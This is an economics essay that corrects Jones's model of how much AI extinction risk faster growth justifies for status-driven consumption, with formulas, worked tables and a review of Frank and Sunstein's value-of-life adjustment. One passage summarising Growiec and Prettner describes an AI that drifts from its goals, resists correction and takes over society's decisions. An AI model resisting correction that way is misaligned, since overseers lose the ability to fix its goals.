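# How much of AI-driven growth is status, and what that implies for a slower, safer pace

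## The choice between growth and catastrophe risk, and where status enters it

Economists use growth-versus-catastrophe models to study how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth in consumption, the goods and services that people use. They have applied these models to artificial intelligence (AI), which may speed up growth by taking over invention, and which many of the people who build it regard as a possible threat to human survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) describes a simple version in which a planner who cares about everyone's welfare must decide how much to use, if at all, a technology that raises growth but carries some probability of killing everybody.

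Delaying AI means giving up some consumption. Suppose AI would raise consumption growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, the generous figure that Jones adopts. If the world waits a year before starting, then on every later date people will have about 8 percent less than they would have had. Waiting makes sense only if the danger it removes is worth more than the goods it postpones. The pace of AI became an active policy question in 2026. That year, the AI Futures Project proposed a monthly cap on the catastrophe risk each company may run, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slower gains in capability (Gan 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*).

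Jones, like most economists, assumes that a person's welfare depends only on their own consumption, so every extra unit of consumption counts in full as a gain. But people value some of what they buy because it helps them keep up with others or get ahead of them. The part of a higher income's value that comes from having more than the neighbors disappears when the neighbors' incomes rise too. A planner who ignores this will overestimate the benefit of faster growth, at least for modest changes in income.

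### Putting consumption and lives on one scale

Economists weigh goods against lives using utility, a number for how well off a person is. Being dead has a utility of zero. If a year of life has a utility of 6 at today's average consumption and 6.7 at twice that consumption, the doubling adds 0.7 to that year's utility.

Curvature (γ) describes how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At γ = 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, going from $20,000 a year to $40,000 adds as much utility as going from $40,000 to $80,000, and every further doubling adds the same amount, so utility has no ceiling. At any γ above 1, utility has a ceiling. At γ = 2, for example, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 adds as much utility as all possible gains beyond $40,000 combined.

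Discounting means giving future welfare less weight than present welfare. Jones starts with a rate of pure impatience, adds the death rate, and subtracts the birth rate because births add people who will enjoy the future. Jones's figures give an effective discount rate (r) of 2 percent a year. At that rate, a good year 35 years from now counts about half as much as a good year now.

The value of a statistical life is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. If 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 in pay to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they give up $10 million to prevent one death on average. Jones uses roughly that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which gives about $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.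 Jones calls this ratio the value of a year of life (v).

It may look odd that a year could be worth six times what a person spends in it. The explanation lies in the formula

v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where u(c) is the utility of a year at consumption c and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. The bottom line prices all of the year's consumption at the value of the last dollar, which buys something the person could easily do without. The top line includes the earlier dollars, which bought food and shelter. With v at 6, a 1 percent chance of losing a year of life is about as bad as losing 6 percent of that year's consumption. This is the exchange rate between danger and growth, and it rests on what individuals will pay when the people around them are not paying too.

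### Relative consumption and the status share

A person's reference group is the people they compare their consumption with, such as neighbors or colleagues. Relative consumption is the person's own consumption compared with the group's average, and economists measure it as either a ratio or a difference. Someone who spends $40,000 a year in a group that averages $50,000 has a relative consumption of 0.8 as a ratio, or minus $10,000 as a difference.

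The status share (α), which the literature calls the degree of positionality, is the fraction of the utility from one more unit of own consumption that comes from standing higher relative to others. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, define it by splitting the effect of an extra dollar in two. The dollar buys something, and it also moves its owner up against the average. Then

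α = (utility gained by moving up) / (utility gained by moving up + utility gained from the purchase itself).

If a raise makes someone ten units better off while colleagues' pay stays the same, and four of the ten come from having moved up among those colleagues, then α, the share of the gain that comes from status, is 0.4. The usual assumption is that α is 0, so only the goods matter. If α were 1, only the comparison would matter, and growth that lifts everybody equally would be worth nothing. Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner (2023), in *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy*, read the survey and happiness research as allowing a share of up to 50 or 60 percent, which would require a large correction to the usual estimate of what growth is worth.

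Economists mostly use one of two formulas with this property, where c is a person's consumption and c̄ is the average consumption of the reference group. In the difference form, well-being depends on c − αc̄. In the ratio form, it depends on c^(1−α) × (c/c̄)^α, which simplifies to c/c̄^α. Either way, a person gains from consuming more and loses when others consume more. Under the difference form with α = 0.4, raising everyone's consumption by $100 benefits each person as much as raising that person's consumption alone by $60.

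"Status" is a slightly misleading word here, because the comparison need not involve vanity or envy. Frank and Sunstein (2001), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position*, point out that people judge many goods against a standard set by what other people own. When that standard rises, goods that used to satisfy their owners no longer do.

### From Veblen to Frank

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that English people of the day would be ashamed to appear in public without shoes and a linen shirt, a standard specific to their time and place. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that people accumulate wealth mainly to outrank each other. He concluded that no general increase in wealth can come near to satisfying them, because what they want rests on "the desire of every one to excel every one else". Veblen did allow that comfort and security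 are real motives at every stage, which in modern terms puts α high but below 1.

In 1949, the Harvard economist James Duesenberry addressed a puzzle about saving. At any one time, richer households save a larger fraction of their income than poorer ones, yet the fraction saved by the United States as a whole did not rise as the country grew richer over the decades. McCormick (2018), in *James Duesenberry as a practitioner of behavioral economics*, explains his solution, now known as the relative income hypothesis. Families spend more when they keep seeing better goods than their own, and families near the bottom see them constantly. If everyone's income doubles, a family near the bottom remains there, still surrounded by better goods, and feels the same pressure to spend.

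The hypothesis later dropped out of the textbooks, replaced by Milton Friedman's theory that households spread their spending over a lifetime without regard to what others spend. McCormick thinks the older theory was better. Economists continued to treat each person's preferences as independent of other people's consumption, and Jones's utility function does the same.

Duesenberry thought people would be content to keep level with everyone else, while Veblen thought they would go on trying to pull ahead. *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (Freer, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that found signs of both motives. Participants earned money at a task and then chose how much to spend on digital decals, which had no use except that peers could see them. Their spending rose about one for one with the average in their peer group, even when the peers were anonymous, and was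 higher still when participants could identify one another. If each person matches every increase by the others, the whole group spends more and nobody's position changes. Because the decals were designed to have no other use, the experiment cannot show how much of the value of a car or a kitchen comes from status.

The term "positional good" comes from the economist Fred Hirsch, whose 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth* dealt with things that growth cannot produce more of. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs his original meaning as scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as Old Master paintings, unspoiled landscapes and jobs at the top of organizations. Hirsch expected these goods to take up more of people's attention as societies grew richer.

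Most economists now use the term "positional good" as Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell, defined it, to mean a good whose value depends heavily on how it compares with what others have. In *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods* (1985), Frank observed that we know what cars our acquaintances drive but not what insurance they buy, so comparison matters more for cars. *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2007) surveyed Swedes and found, much as Frank would have predicted, that income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety were not.

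The two meanings overlap but are not the same. Hirsch counts access to the seashore as positional because the shore is limited, even though people enjoy the sea for its own sake. Frank counts housing as positional, even though builders can always put up more of it. The status share α measures comparison, so it fits Frank's meaning. Even if nobody cared about status, competition for Hirsch's scarce goods could waste some of the gains from growth, and α would not include that loss.

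### When three incomes double

In this example, Ana, Ben and Carla spend everything they earn and compare themselves only with each other. Prices stay the same. The table gives each person's consumption and, in brackets, that consumption divided by the average consumption of the other two.

| | At the start | All three incomes double | Only Ben's income doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $20,000 (0.40) | $40,000 (0.40) | $20,000 (0.29) |
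| Ben | $40,000 (1.00) | $80,000 (1.00) | $80,000 (2.00) |
| Carla | $60,000 (2.00) | $120,000 (2.00) | $60,000 (1.20) |

When all three incomes double, everyone can buy twice as much. Ana can fix the roof and see a dentist, which are real gains. But the figures in brackets do not change, and Carla is still first and Ana still last. If only one house had a view of the lake, Carla could outbid the others for it both before and after the doubling.

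When only Ben's income doubles, he gets the same extra goods as when everyone's does, and he also overtakes Carla. Ana and Carla lose no money, but their relative standing falls. With logarithmic utility, the ratio form and α = 0.4, Ben gains 0.69 units of utility if only his income doubles and 0.42, or 60 percent as much, if the others' incomes double too. Ana loses 0.13 units and Carla loses 0.20 when only Ben's income doubles.

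Most evidence on what money is worth to people comes from individuals who take a job, turn one down or buy something while nothing changes for everyone else. That resembles the last column of the table, whereas economy-wide growth resembles the middle column. Frank and Sunstein noticed the same mismatch in how governments value safety. A worker who accepts lower pay for a safer job falls behind other workers, and so will give up less pay for a given gain in safety. If a regulation makes all workers give up the same pay for the same safety, nobody falls behind, and each should be willing to give up more. Frank and Sunstein therefore proposed that American agencies, which then valued a statistical life at about $4 million, should use between $4.7 million and $7 million.

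Their argument depends on safety being much less positional than income, as the Swedish answers suggest it is. The same difference matters for AI. Part of what people would gain from faster growth is status, which cancels out when everyone gains together. In a catastrophe they would lose their lives, which are worth having whether or not their neighbors survive.

Brekke and Howarth (1998), in *The Social Contingency of Wants*, made a similar correction for climate change. They took William Nordhaus's well-known model of the trade-off between economic growth and global warming and let the benefit of consumption depend on social norms. The best path for greenhouse gas emissions was highly sensitive to this change. No published model appears to do the same for AI and extinction, so an estimate has to combine Jones's formulas with those from the research on status.

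If a share α of each person's gain cancels when everyone gains, the catastrophe risk worth accepting for a small addition to growth falls by about that share, so a status share of 40 percent cuts it by about 40 percent. This rule can be badly wrong for the enormous jumps in income that some people expect from AI. The value of a large jump depends on how quickly utility levels off as consumption rises, and it may level off more slowly when everyone's consumption rises together than when one person's does. In that case, the correction for status can shrink to nothing or even raise the acceptable risk. The answer also depends on what AI provides, since a cure for a disease has a smaller status share than a faster car.

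## How the standard model decides how much risk growth is worth

Jones sets out two models. In the simpler one, society can use AI for a while and then stop. While AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g and humanity faces a yearly probability δ of extinction. After T years, each survivor consumes

c = c₀ × e^(gT),

where c₀ is consumption today, and the probability that there are any survivors is e^(−δT). Jones keeps the arithmetic short by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which people consume c every year forever. For N people and a discount rate r, expected welfare is then

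e^(−δT) × u(c) × N/r.

The planner picks the T that makes this as large as possible.

### When to stop

Running AI a little longer adds a chance δ of losing everything, which costs each person δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and since each extra dollar is worth u′(c), the benefit to each person is g × c × u′(c). The number of people and the discount rate multiply both amounts equally, so they cancel. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

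δ × u(c) < g × c × u′(c).

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) leaves the value of a year of life on the left:

v(c) < g/δ.

Society should run AI until v(c) equals the benefit-risk ratio g/δ, where g is the yearly growth from AI and δ is the yearly probability of extinction.

In Jones's main case, AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a 1 percent yearly existential risk. A year of life is worth v times a year's consumption, and v is 6 today, so a 1 percent risk is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. AI adds 10 percent, so starting is worthwhile. As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them while their lives are worth at least as much as before. Once v reaches 10, the ratio of growth to risk, the harm from another year of AI equals the benefit.

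How soon that happens depends on curvature. Jones uses the utility function

u(c) = ū − 1/[(γ − 1) × c^(γ−1)] for γ above 1, and u(c) = ū + ln c for γ = 1.

The constant ū reflects the value of being alive at all, and Jones sets it so that v equals 6 today. The table lists consumption in multiples of today's level.

| γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption when v reaches 10 | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
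|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

A planner with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At γ = 2, the planner stops once consumption has risen 57 percent.

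With logarithmic utility, the planner uses AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 percent. If the risk is 2 percent, the ratio falls to 5, which is already below today's v of 6, so the planner never starts. The cutoff is a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent for every γ, because v is 6 today in every version. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration and thinks the real uncertainty surely covers both.

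With logarithmic utility, a safer technology can also make extinction more likely, because society would use so much more of it. If the yearly risk were only 0.5 percent, the planner would run AI for 140 years, until consumption was more than a million times today's, and the total risk of extinction would rise to 50 percent.

These figures come from the 2023 working paper, which Jones (2024) published as *The AI Dilemma* in *American Economic Review: Insights*. The slides of Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, still give 33 percent for logarithmic utility. For a γ of 2 or 3 they give "2% or less", which fits the table's 2 percent at γ = 3 but not its 4 percent at γ = 2.

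### A single gamble

In the second model, society either adopts AI or does not, and cannot stop partway. Adopting it carries a one-time probability δ that everyone dies immediately. If they survive, consumption grows at 10 percent a year forever, instead of 2 percent without AI. This version needs no guess about the yearly risk, because Jones solves for the highest risk worth taking.

Let W(g) be average yearly utility over the whole future when consumption grows at rate g, with later years counting for less. If AI leaves death rates unchanged, Jones's formula simplifies to

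W(g) = ū − [1/(γ − 1)] × r/[r + (γ − 1)g].

Adopting AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × W(10%) is greater than W(2%). The risk cutoff, at which the two are equal, is

δ* = 1 − W(2%)/W(10%).

With an effective discount rate of 2 percent and γ = 2, average utility is 6.50 without AI and 6.83 with it. The cutoff is 1 − 6.50/6.83, or 4.9 percent. The table gives the other cases, including one in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. Utility today is 6 in every row.

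| γ | Highest possible utility (ū) | Average utility without AI | Average utility at 10% growth | Cutoff at 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 6.99 | 10.76 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 7 | 6.50 | 6.83 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.33 | 6.45 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Jones uses 1.01 in the first row as a stand-in for logarithmic utility, since the formula breaks down at exactly 1.

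In the last column, a planner with γ = 3 would refuse infinite consumption if it came with a 3 percent risk, because utility has a ceiling. At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Doubling today's consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5, multiplying consumption by ten raises it to 6.9, and it can never exceed 7. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would bring utility to 6.5 in about 35 years anyway, so infinite consumption raises average utility by only half a unit, from 6.5 to 7. The planner has to risk all 7 units to gain that half, and so would accept a risk of at most 0.5/7, or 7.1 percent.

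If utility is exactly logarithmic, it has no ceiling, so the planner would accept any gamble on infinite consumption short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a γ above 1.

Stanford GSB Insights (2024) quotes Jones saying that growth of 10 percent a year "would be just as good as a singularity", the imagined moment when growth becomes infinite. That is roughly true when γ is 2 or 3, because the two cutoffs are close together, but far from true near γ = 1, where the cutoff is 35 percent for 10 percent growth and 93 percent for a singularity.

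Giving more weight to the future makes the planner more cautious, because there is more to lose. If the effective discount rate falls from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent at γ = 3. The cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate does. These results assume that AI only raises consumption. Jones finds much higher cutoffs if AI also lengthens lives.

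### What 10 percent growth assumes

Jones assumed growth of 10 percent a year to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Nobody has observed an advanced economy sustaining that rate for decades. His slides show American income per person following a trend of 2 percent annual growth since the late nineteenth century, through electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. One explanation Jones offers is that each of these inventions kept growth from slowing. AI might do the same and hold growth at 2 percent for a while longer.

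The cutoffs shrink quickly under more modest assumptions. If AI doubled growth to 4 percent, the formula above would give cutoffs of about 12 percent at γ = 1.01, 2.5 percent at γ = 2 and 1 percent at γ = 3. The simpler model is also tilted toward AI, because it has no growth without AI and so all 10 percent counts as AI's contribution. If 2 points of that growth would have happened without AI, the benefit-risk ratio in the main case is 8 instead of 10. The acceptable total risk falls from 33 to 22 percent with logarithmic utility, and from about 4 to 3 percent at γ = 2.

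### Growiec and Prettner's stricter limits

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume much faster growth than Jones but accept much less risk. ("P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI wipes out humanity.) They consider an AI that can do all economically valuable work and that takes over society's main decisions. Growth could then approach the pace at which computing hardware accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. They argue that without a takeover, slow human decisions would keep growth at 1.75 percent.

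Their main addition to Jones is that extinction may come late. An AI might start out with good goals and drift away from them, or refuse correction when people discover that the original goals were mistaken. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth to 30 percent a year. A planner should then accept:

- an immediate risk of extinction of at most 0.28 percent;
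- a risk of at most 1.2 percent that the AI resists correction and causes extinction after 50 years;
- certain extinction, but only if it is at least 196 years away.

If the danger keeps building as the economy grows, in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never build the AI.

As in Jones's models, the limit on immediate risk depends heavily on the curvature of utility. With the same growth and discount rates, the limit is 45 percent for logarithmic utility and about 0.0005 percent, or 1 in 200,000, at γ = 2. Even the planner with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

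The gap between 0.28 percent and Jones's cutoffs is surprising, given that Growiec and Prettner assume three times as much growth. It comes mostly from the value Growiec and Prettner implicitly place on a year of life. Jones adjusts the constant in the utility function to match the pay people accept for risky work. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at bare subsistence and measure consumption in multiples of that level. The limits they report imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. That number would be plausible as dollars per year, but it is very large as a multiple of subsistence.

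On that scale, a year of life at γ = 1.5 is worth about 430 years of consumption, or roughly $20 million, compared with 6 years, or $250,000, in Jones's calibration. At γ = 2, it is worth about 47,000 years. Resetting v to 6 and leaving the rest of the preferred case unchanged raises the limit on immediate risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Growiec and Prettner's point about delayed extinction still holds after this change, but their very low limits are poor evidence that growth is worth almost no risk.

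Gan avoids the problem by reporting lost services and catastrophe risk separately. A planner who has to choose between them still has to decide how much loss of services a given reduction in risk is worth.

### One utility function for two kinds of gain

Jones's exchange rate is based on how people weigh small risks to their own lives against their own pay. Applying it to humanity requires two extrapolations. The one about deaths assumes that a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones points out that many people would disagree, and that their view could justify lower cutoffs.

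The benefit side of the stopping rule, g × c × u′(c), contains the extrapolation for consumption. The term u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar to one person when everyone else's income stays the same. Jones multiplies it by N, as if a raise for everyone were worth N times as much as a raise for one person alone. That is correct only if the status share α is zero, because N people cannot all move up relative to one another. The cost side, δ × u(c), needs no adjustment for status.

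Growiec and Prettner's utility function depends on humanity's total consumption and likewise has no term for anyone's position. They discuss a more general welfare function that gives extra weight to the poor, but this concerns how a planner adds up people's welfare and still leaves out comparisons between people. They also warn that individuals' attitudes to risk, which they use to choose γ, may be a bad guide to how much risk humanity should run.

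Both papers account for people getting less out of each extra purchase as they grow richer. As Jones puts it in his slides, nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV. This effect is separate from status. A fourth television adds little to its owner's life however many the neighbors have, whereas a first car may feel like less of an achievement once everyone on the street has one.

Extrapolating consumption also affects the shape of the utility curve. At γ = 2, Jones's function gives the same utility, 6.5, to an American who consumes twice the average today and to an average American 35 years from now, after growth of 2 percent a year has doubled everyone's consumption. It also values a year of either person's life at 13 years of consumption at that doubled level. The two differ in relative position, since the first consumes much more than most other people and the second consumes about as much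 as they do.

Jones also applies the same curve to lower consumption to explain why poorer people might favor AI. At half of average American consumption, v is only 2.5 when γ = 2. Someone at that level would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent in exchange for 10 percent growth, compared with 1.7 percent for the average American. But if poorer people want growth partly to catch up with their neighbors, growth that raises every income at the same rate would not help them do so.

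## How the correction works for small changes in growth and risk

Jones counts a raise for everyone as N times a raise for one person. The correction makes each person's utility, U(c, c̄), depend on both their own consumption c and the average consumption c̄ of their reference group.

Let U₁ be the change in a person's utility when their own consumption rises by a dollar and average consumption stays the same. Let U₂ be the change when the average rises by a dollar and their own consumption stays the same. If people mind falling behind, U₂ is negative.

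For someone who consumes the average amount, a dollar added to the average takes away as much standing as a dollar of their own would add. The loss therefore equals the status part of U₁, which is α × U₁. When everyone gets one more dollar, each person feels both effects at once:

U₁ + U₂ = U₁ − αU₁ = (1 − α) × U₁.

A year of AI adds g × c to everyone's consumption, so another year is worthwhile as long as

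δ × U < g × c × (1 − α) × U₁.

Dividing both sides by δ × c × U₁ gives the corrected stopping rule:

v < (1 − α) × g/δ, where v = U/(U₁ × c).

The pay that workers give up for safer jobs already reflects U₁, so the correction leaves the value of a year of life at 6 and reduces only the benefit of growth.

Suppose AI could give everyone a single, permanent 1 percent rise in consumption. At v = 6, a planner who ignores status would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 1 in 600 to get it. If the planner corrects for a status share of 0.4, the limit falls to 1 in 1,000. The highest yearly risk at which the planner would start using AI for 10 percent growth falls in the same proportion, from about 1.7 percent to 1 percent.

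### Jones's main case with status included

In Jones's main case, AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, and the planner also chooses how long to run it. That choice depends on how v rises as everyone gets richer together. With logarithmic utility and the ratio form of comparison, a person in a society where everyone consumes c times today's level has utility

6 + (1 − α) × ln c.

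If one person alone gets 1 percent more, that person's utility rises by 0.01 at any level of consumption, so v is given by the same expression. The planner stops when

6 + (1 − α) × ln c* = (1 − α) × 10,

which rearranges to

ln c* = 10 − 6/(1 − α).

At γ = 2, the same steps give v = 7c^(1−α) − 1, and the planner again stops when v reaches (1 − α) × 10. Jones calculated only the first row of the table, where α is zero. The other rows come from combining Jones's model with the ratio form.

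| Status share (α) | v at which the planner stops | Rise in consumption, γ = 1 | Years of AI, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 28-fold | 33 | 28% | 3.9% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 12-fold | 25 | 22% | 3.1% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 4-fold | 14 | 13% | 1.9% |
| 0.4 or more | 6 or less | none | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The total risk that the planner accepts falls faster than the benefit of growth. With logarithmic utility, a status share of 0.2 cuts the benefit by a fifth but the accepted risk by a third, and a share of 0.4 cuts that risk to zero. This happens because v is already 6 on the day AI starts. Without status, the planner runs AI while v climbs from 6 to 10. With a status share of 0.2, v has to climb only from 6 to 8. This is half the distance but takes more than half the time, because v rises more slowly when part of everyone's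 gain cancels out.

The choice between the ratio and difference forms matters little here. With logarithmic utility, both give the same total risks. At γ = 2, the difference form gives 2.5 percent at a share of 0.2, compared with 3.1 percent for the ratio form, and 1.4 percent compared with 1.9 percent at a share of 0.3. At a share of 0.4, the planner refuses to start in every version, because that decision depends only on the first small step.

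Even a fairly large status share does not make a planner with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) cautious. With a share of 0.3, the planner still accepts a risk of about one in eight that everyone dies in return for four times the consumption. Raising γ from 1 to 2 with no correction for status reduces the accepted risk by more, from 33 to 4.4 percent.

### The status share at which AI is not worth starting

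The planner refuses to start when (1 − α) × g/δ is no higher than today's v. The status share at which that happens is

α = 1 − v × δ/g,

or 1 − 6δ/g in Jones's calibration. The table changes one number at a time from the main case.

| Case | Status share at which the planner refuses |
|---|---|
| Main case: 10% growth, 1% yearly risk, v = 6 | 0.40 |
| AI adds 20% growth | 0.70 |
| AI adds 8% growth | 0.25 |
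| Yearly risk of 0.5% | 0.70 |
| Yearly risk of 1.5% | 0.10 |
| Yearly risk of 2% | refuses at any share |
| v = 4.5 | 0.55 |

The 8 percent case applies if the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI. Subtracting that growth lowers the threshold from 0.40 to 0.25.

The case with v at 4.5 comes from Jones's later figures. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) puts American consumption per person in 2023 at about $56,000, instead of the earlier $40,000, and keeps the value of a statistical life at $10 million. A year of life is then worth about 4.5 years of consumption, which makes the planner more willing to accept risk and raises the threshold to 0.55.

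A status share (α) of 0.5 has the same effect on the decision to start as doubling the yearly risk of extinction. Jones made up the 1 and 2 percent figures for that risk, so it is probably less certain than α.

The correction also matters much less when AI is far from the threshold. If the yearly risk is 0.5 percent, the planner with logarithmic utility accepts a total risk of 50 percent when the status share α is zero and 39 percent when it is 0.4. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the planner rejects AI altogether when α is 0.4, but here the same share lowers the accepted total risk by only about a fifth. A status share of 40 percent therefore does not by itself imply any particular policy on AI.

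### Adjusting growth or the value of life, but not both

Dividing both sides of the corrected rule by 1 − α gives

v/(1 − α) < g/δ.

The right side is now Jones's original benefit-risk ratio, and the adjustment for status appears in the value of life instead. The quantity v/(1 − α) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, when everyone pays for it together. At a status share of 0.4, it is 6/0.6, or 10.

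An economist can therefore keep v at 6 and discount growth from 10 percent to 6 percent, or keep growth at 10 percent and raise v to 10, but doing both would count the correction twice. With either adjustment, the planner is indifferent at a yearly risk of 1 percent.

The error is large even for a modest status share. With α = 0.2 and logarithmic utility, the correct answer is to run AI for 25 years at a total risk of 22 percent. An economist who raised v to 7.5 and also cut the benefit of growth by a fifth would stop after 5 years, at a total risk of about 5 percent.

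Someone could easily make this mistake without noticing. A government might raise its official value of a statistical life to allow for status, and an economist might then use that value in a model that discounts growth for the same reason. Frank and Sunstein proposed this kind of adjustment to the official value.

### Frank and Sunstein's higher value of life

Frank and Sunstein use an example to show why wages can understate what safety is worth. Two workers each choose between a safe job at $300 a week and a risky one at $350. Each values safety at $100 a week. Earning more than the other worker is also worth $100 to each, and earning less is as bad as losing $100.

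If both workers take the safe job, each has satisfaction worth $400. If one then switches to the risky job, that worker gets $350 in pay plus $100 for being ahead, or $450. The one left in the safe job drops to $300 and would do better by switching too. Both end up in risky jobs with satisfaction worth $350. An economist who observed their choices would conclude that safety is worth less than $50 a week to them, when it is worth $100.

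Frank and Sunstein estimate the size of this distortion using what they call the elasticity of position, the percentage by which a person's income would have to rise to make up for a 1 percent rise in everyone else's. For someone with an average income, it equals the status share α. They estimate this elasticity in two ways.

In a survey by three Dutch economists, a family needed about 3.3 percent more income to make up for a 10 percent rise in other people's, which implies a status share of about one-third. Frank and Sunstein chose this estimate as the most conservative they could find. Other surveys, which asked how much income a family needs to get along, implied an elasticity of 1, but they rejected that figure as extreme because it would mean that society could provide safety essentially for free.

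The other estimate uses pay. If workers care about their rank among colleagues, the most productive should accept less than they produce in return for being at the top, and the least productive should receive more than they produce. Pay would then rise by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of output, and by even less where colleagues work closely together. Pay rose by 70 cents among real estate agents, who see little of each other, by 24 cents among car salespeople, and by less than 9 cents among research chemists, who work in close groups.

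Frank and Sunstein assume that real estate agents do not care about rank, so the 30 cents missing from their pay must have other causes. They round the chemists' figure up to 10 cents and add the 30 cents to get 40 cents. On this estimate, a chemist would be as happy with a $4,000 raise that nobody else gets as with a $10,000 raise for everyone. That implies a status share of 0.6.

Frank and Sunstein then reduce both adjustments, because workers at the same firm usually share the same safety conditions. A worker who joins a safer firm at lower pay does not fall behind the new colleagues, who have made the same trade. For illustration, Frank and Sunstein assume that colleagues make up half of each person's reference group. The value of a statistical life then rises by 17 percent on the survey estimate and 75 percent on the pay estimate. These increases raise the $4 million that they take as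 the government's figure to about $4.7 million and $7 million, the two ends of their proposed range.

Raising a value from $4 million to $4.7 million has the same effect as a status share of about 0.15 in the corrected rule, and raising it to $7 million has the same effect as a share of about 0.43. These shares are lower than the underlying one-third and 0.6 because of the allowance for colleagues. The low end, $4.7 million, is too low by Frank and Sunstein's own definition. If a worker will pay $1,000 alone and the status share is one-third, a dollar that everyone pays hurts the worker only two-thirds as much as a dollar paid alone, so the worker should be willing to pay $1,500 when everyone else pays too. Frank and Sunstein add a third of $1,000 instead and get $1,333. With consistent arithmetic, the increase after allowing for colleagues is 25 percent instead of 17, and the low end becomes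 $5 million.

Applying Frank and Sunstein's percentages to Jones's v of 6 gives a value between about 7 and 10.5. At 7, the planner with logarithmic utility still accepts a total extinction risk of 26 percent in the main case, but at 10.5 the planner does not start using AI. The range is therefore too wide to settle whether AI is worth using at a yearly risk of 1 percent.

Their allowance for colleagues also matters for the simple 1 − α rule, which assumes that a worker who buys safety is the only one paying. Estimates of the value of life come largely from wages. If half of each worker's reference group makes the same trade, wages already reflect part of the correction, and the factor becomes

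(1 − α)/(1 − α/2).

At a status share of 0.4, this is 0.75 instead of 0.6. The planner with logarithmic utility would run AI for 20 years at a total risk of 18 percent, whereas under the simple rule that planner would not start. The threshold in the main case rises from 0.40 to 0.57. Frank and Sunstein chose one-half only for illustration, so the true threshold could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.57, or somewhat higher.

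### Objections to the adjustment

Kniesner and Viscusi (2002), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis*, reject Frank and Sunstein's proposal altogether. They see no reason to believe that relative position matters much for personal decisions or for evaluating regulations, so they would not change existing evaluations. They think agencies would gain more from doing conventional cost-benefit studies carefully and acting on the results.

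Kniesner (2019), in *Behavioral Economics and the Value of a Statistical Life*, adds that an extra $1,000 from an unglamorous and dangerous job is unlikely to bring much social status. That is a fair point about the job's prestige, but neighbors see the car or house that the money buys and may know nothing about the accident rate at work.

Another reply, *Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, accepts that comparisons may matter but argues that they could push the correction in either direction. The chemists' figures imply that people would give up $6,000 of a $10,000 raise to keep their coworkers from getting the same raise. Some people might, but others would pay to raise their coworkers' salaries, and the reply cites evidence that only a minority behave as Frank and Sunstein assume.

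This objection affects the size of α more than the form of the rule. For small changes, the planner needs the average status share. If a third of people had a share of 0.6 and everyone else had none, the average would be 0.2. People who are pleased when others get richer have a negative share, which lowers the average further. If they made the average negative, growth for everyone would be worth more than it is in Jones's model, and the correction would raise the acceptable risk.

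The same reply questions the assumption that people compare incomes more than they compare safety. If workers also value being safer than their colleagues, part of the measured value of safety disappears when everyone becomes safer together. Suppose that part is a share β. The rule becomes

(1 − β) × v < (1 − α) × g/δ.

If α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the benefit of growth falls by a quarter relative to the value of life. If α and β are equal, the two adjustments cancel and Jones's original rule holds. Frank and Sunstein acknowledge that people may compare safety too, but they expect the effect to be weaker because other people's safety is hard to see.

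### What the wage study tested

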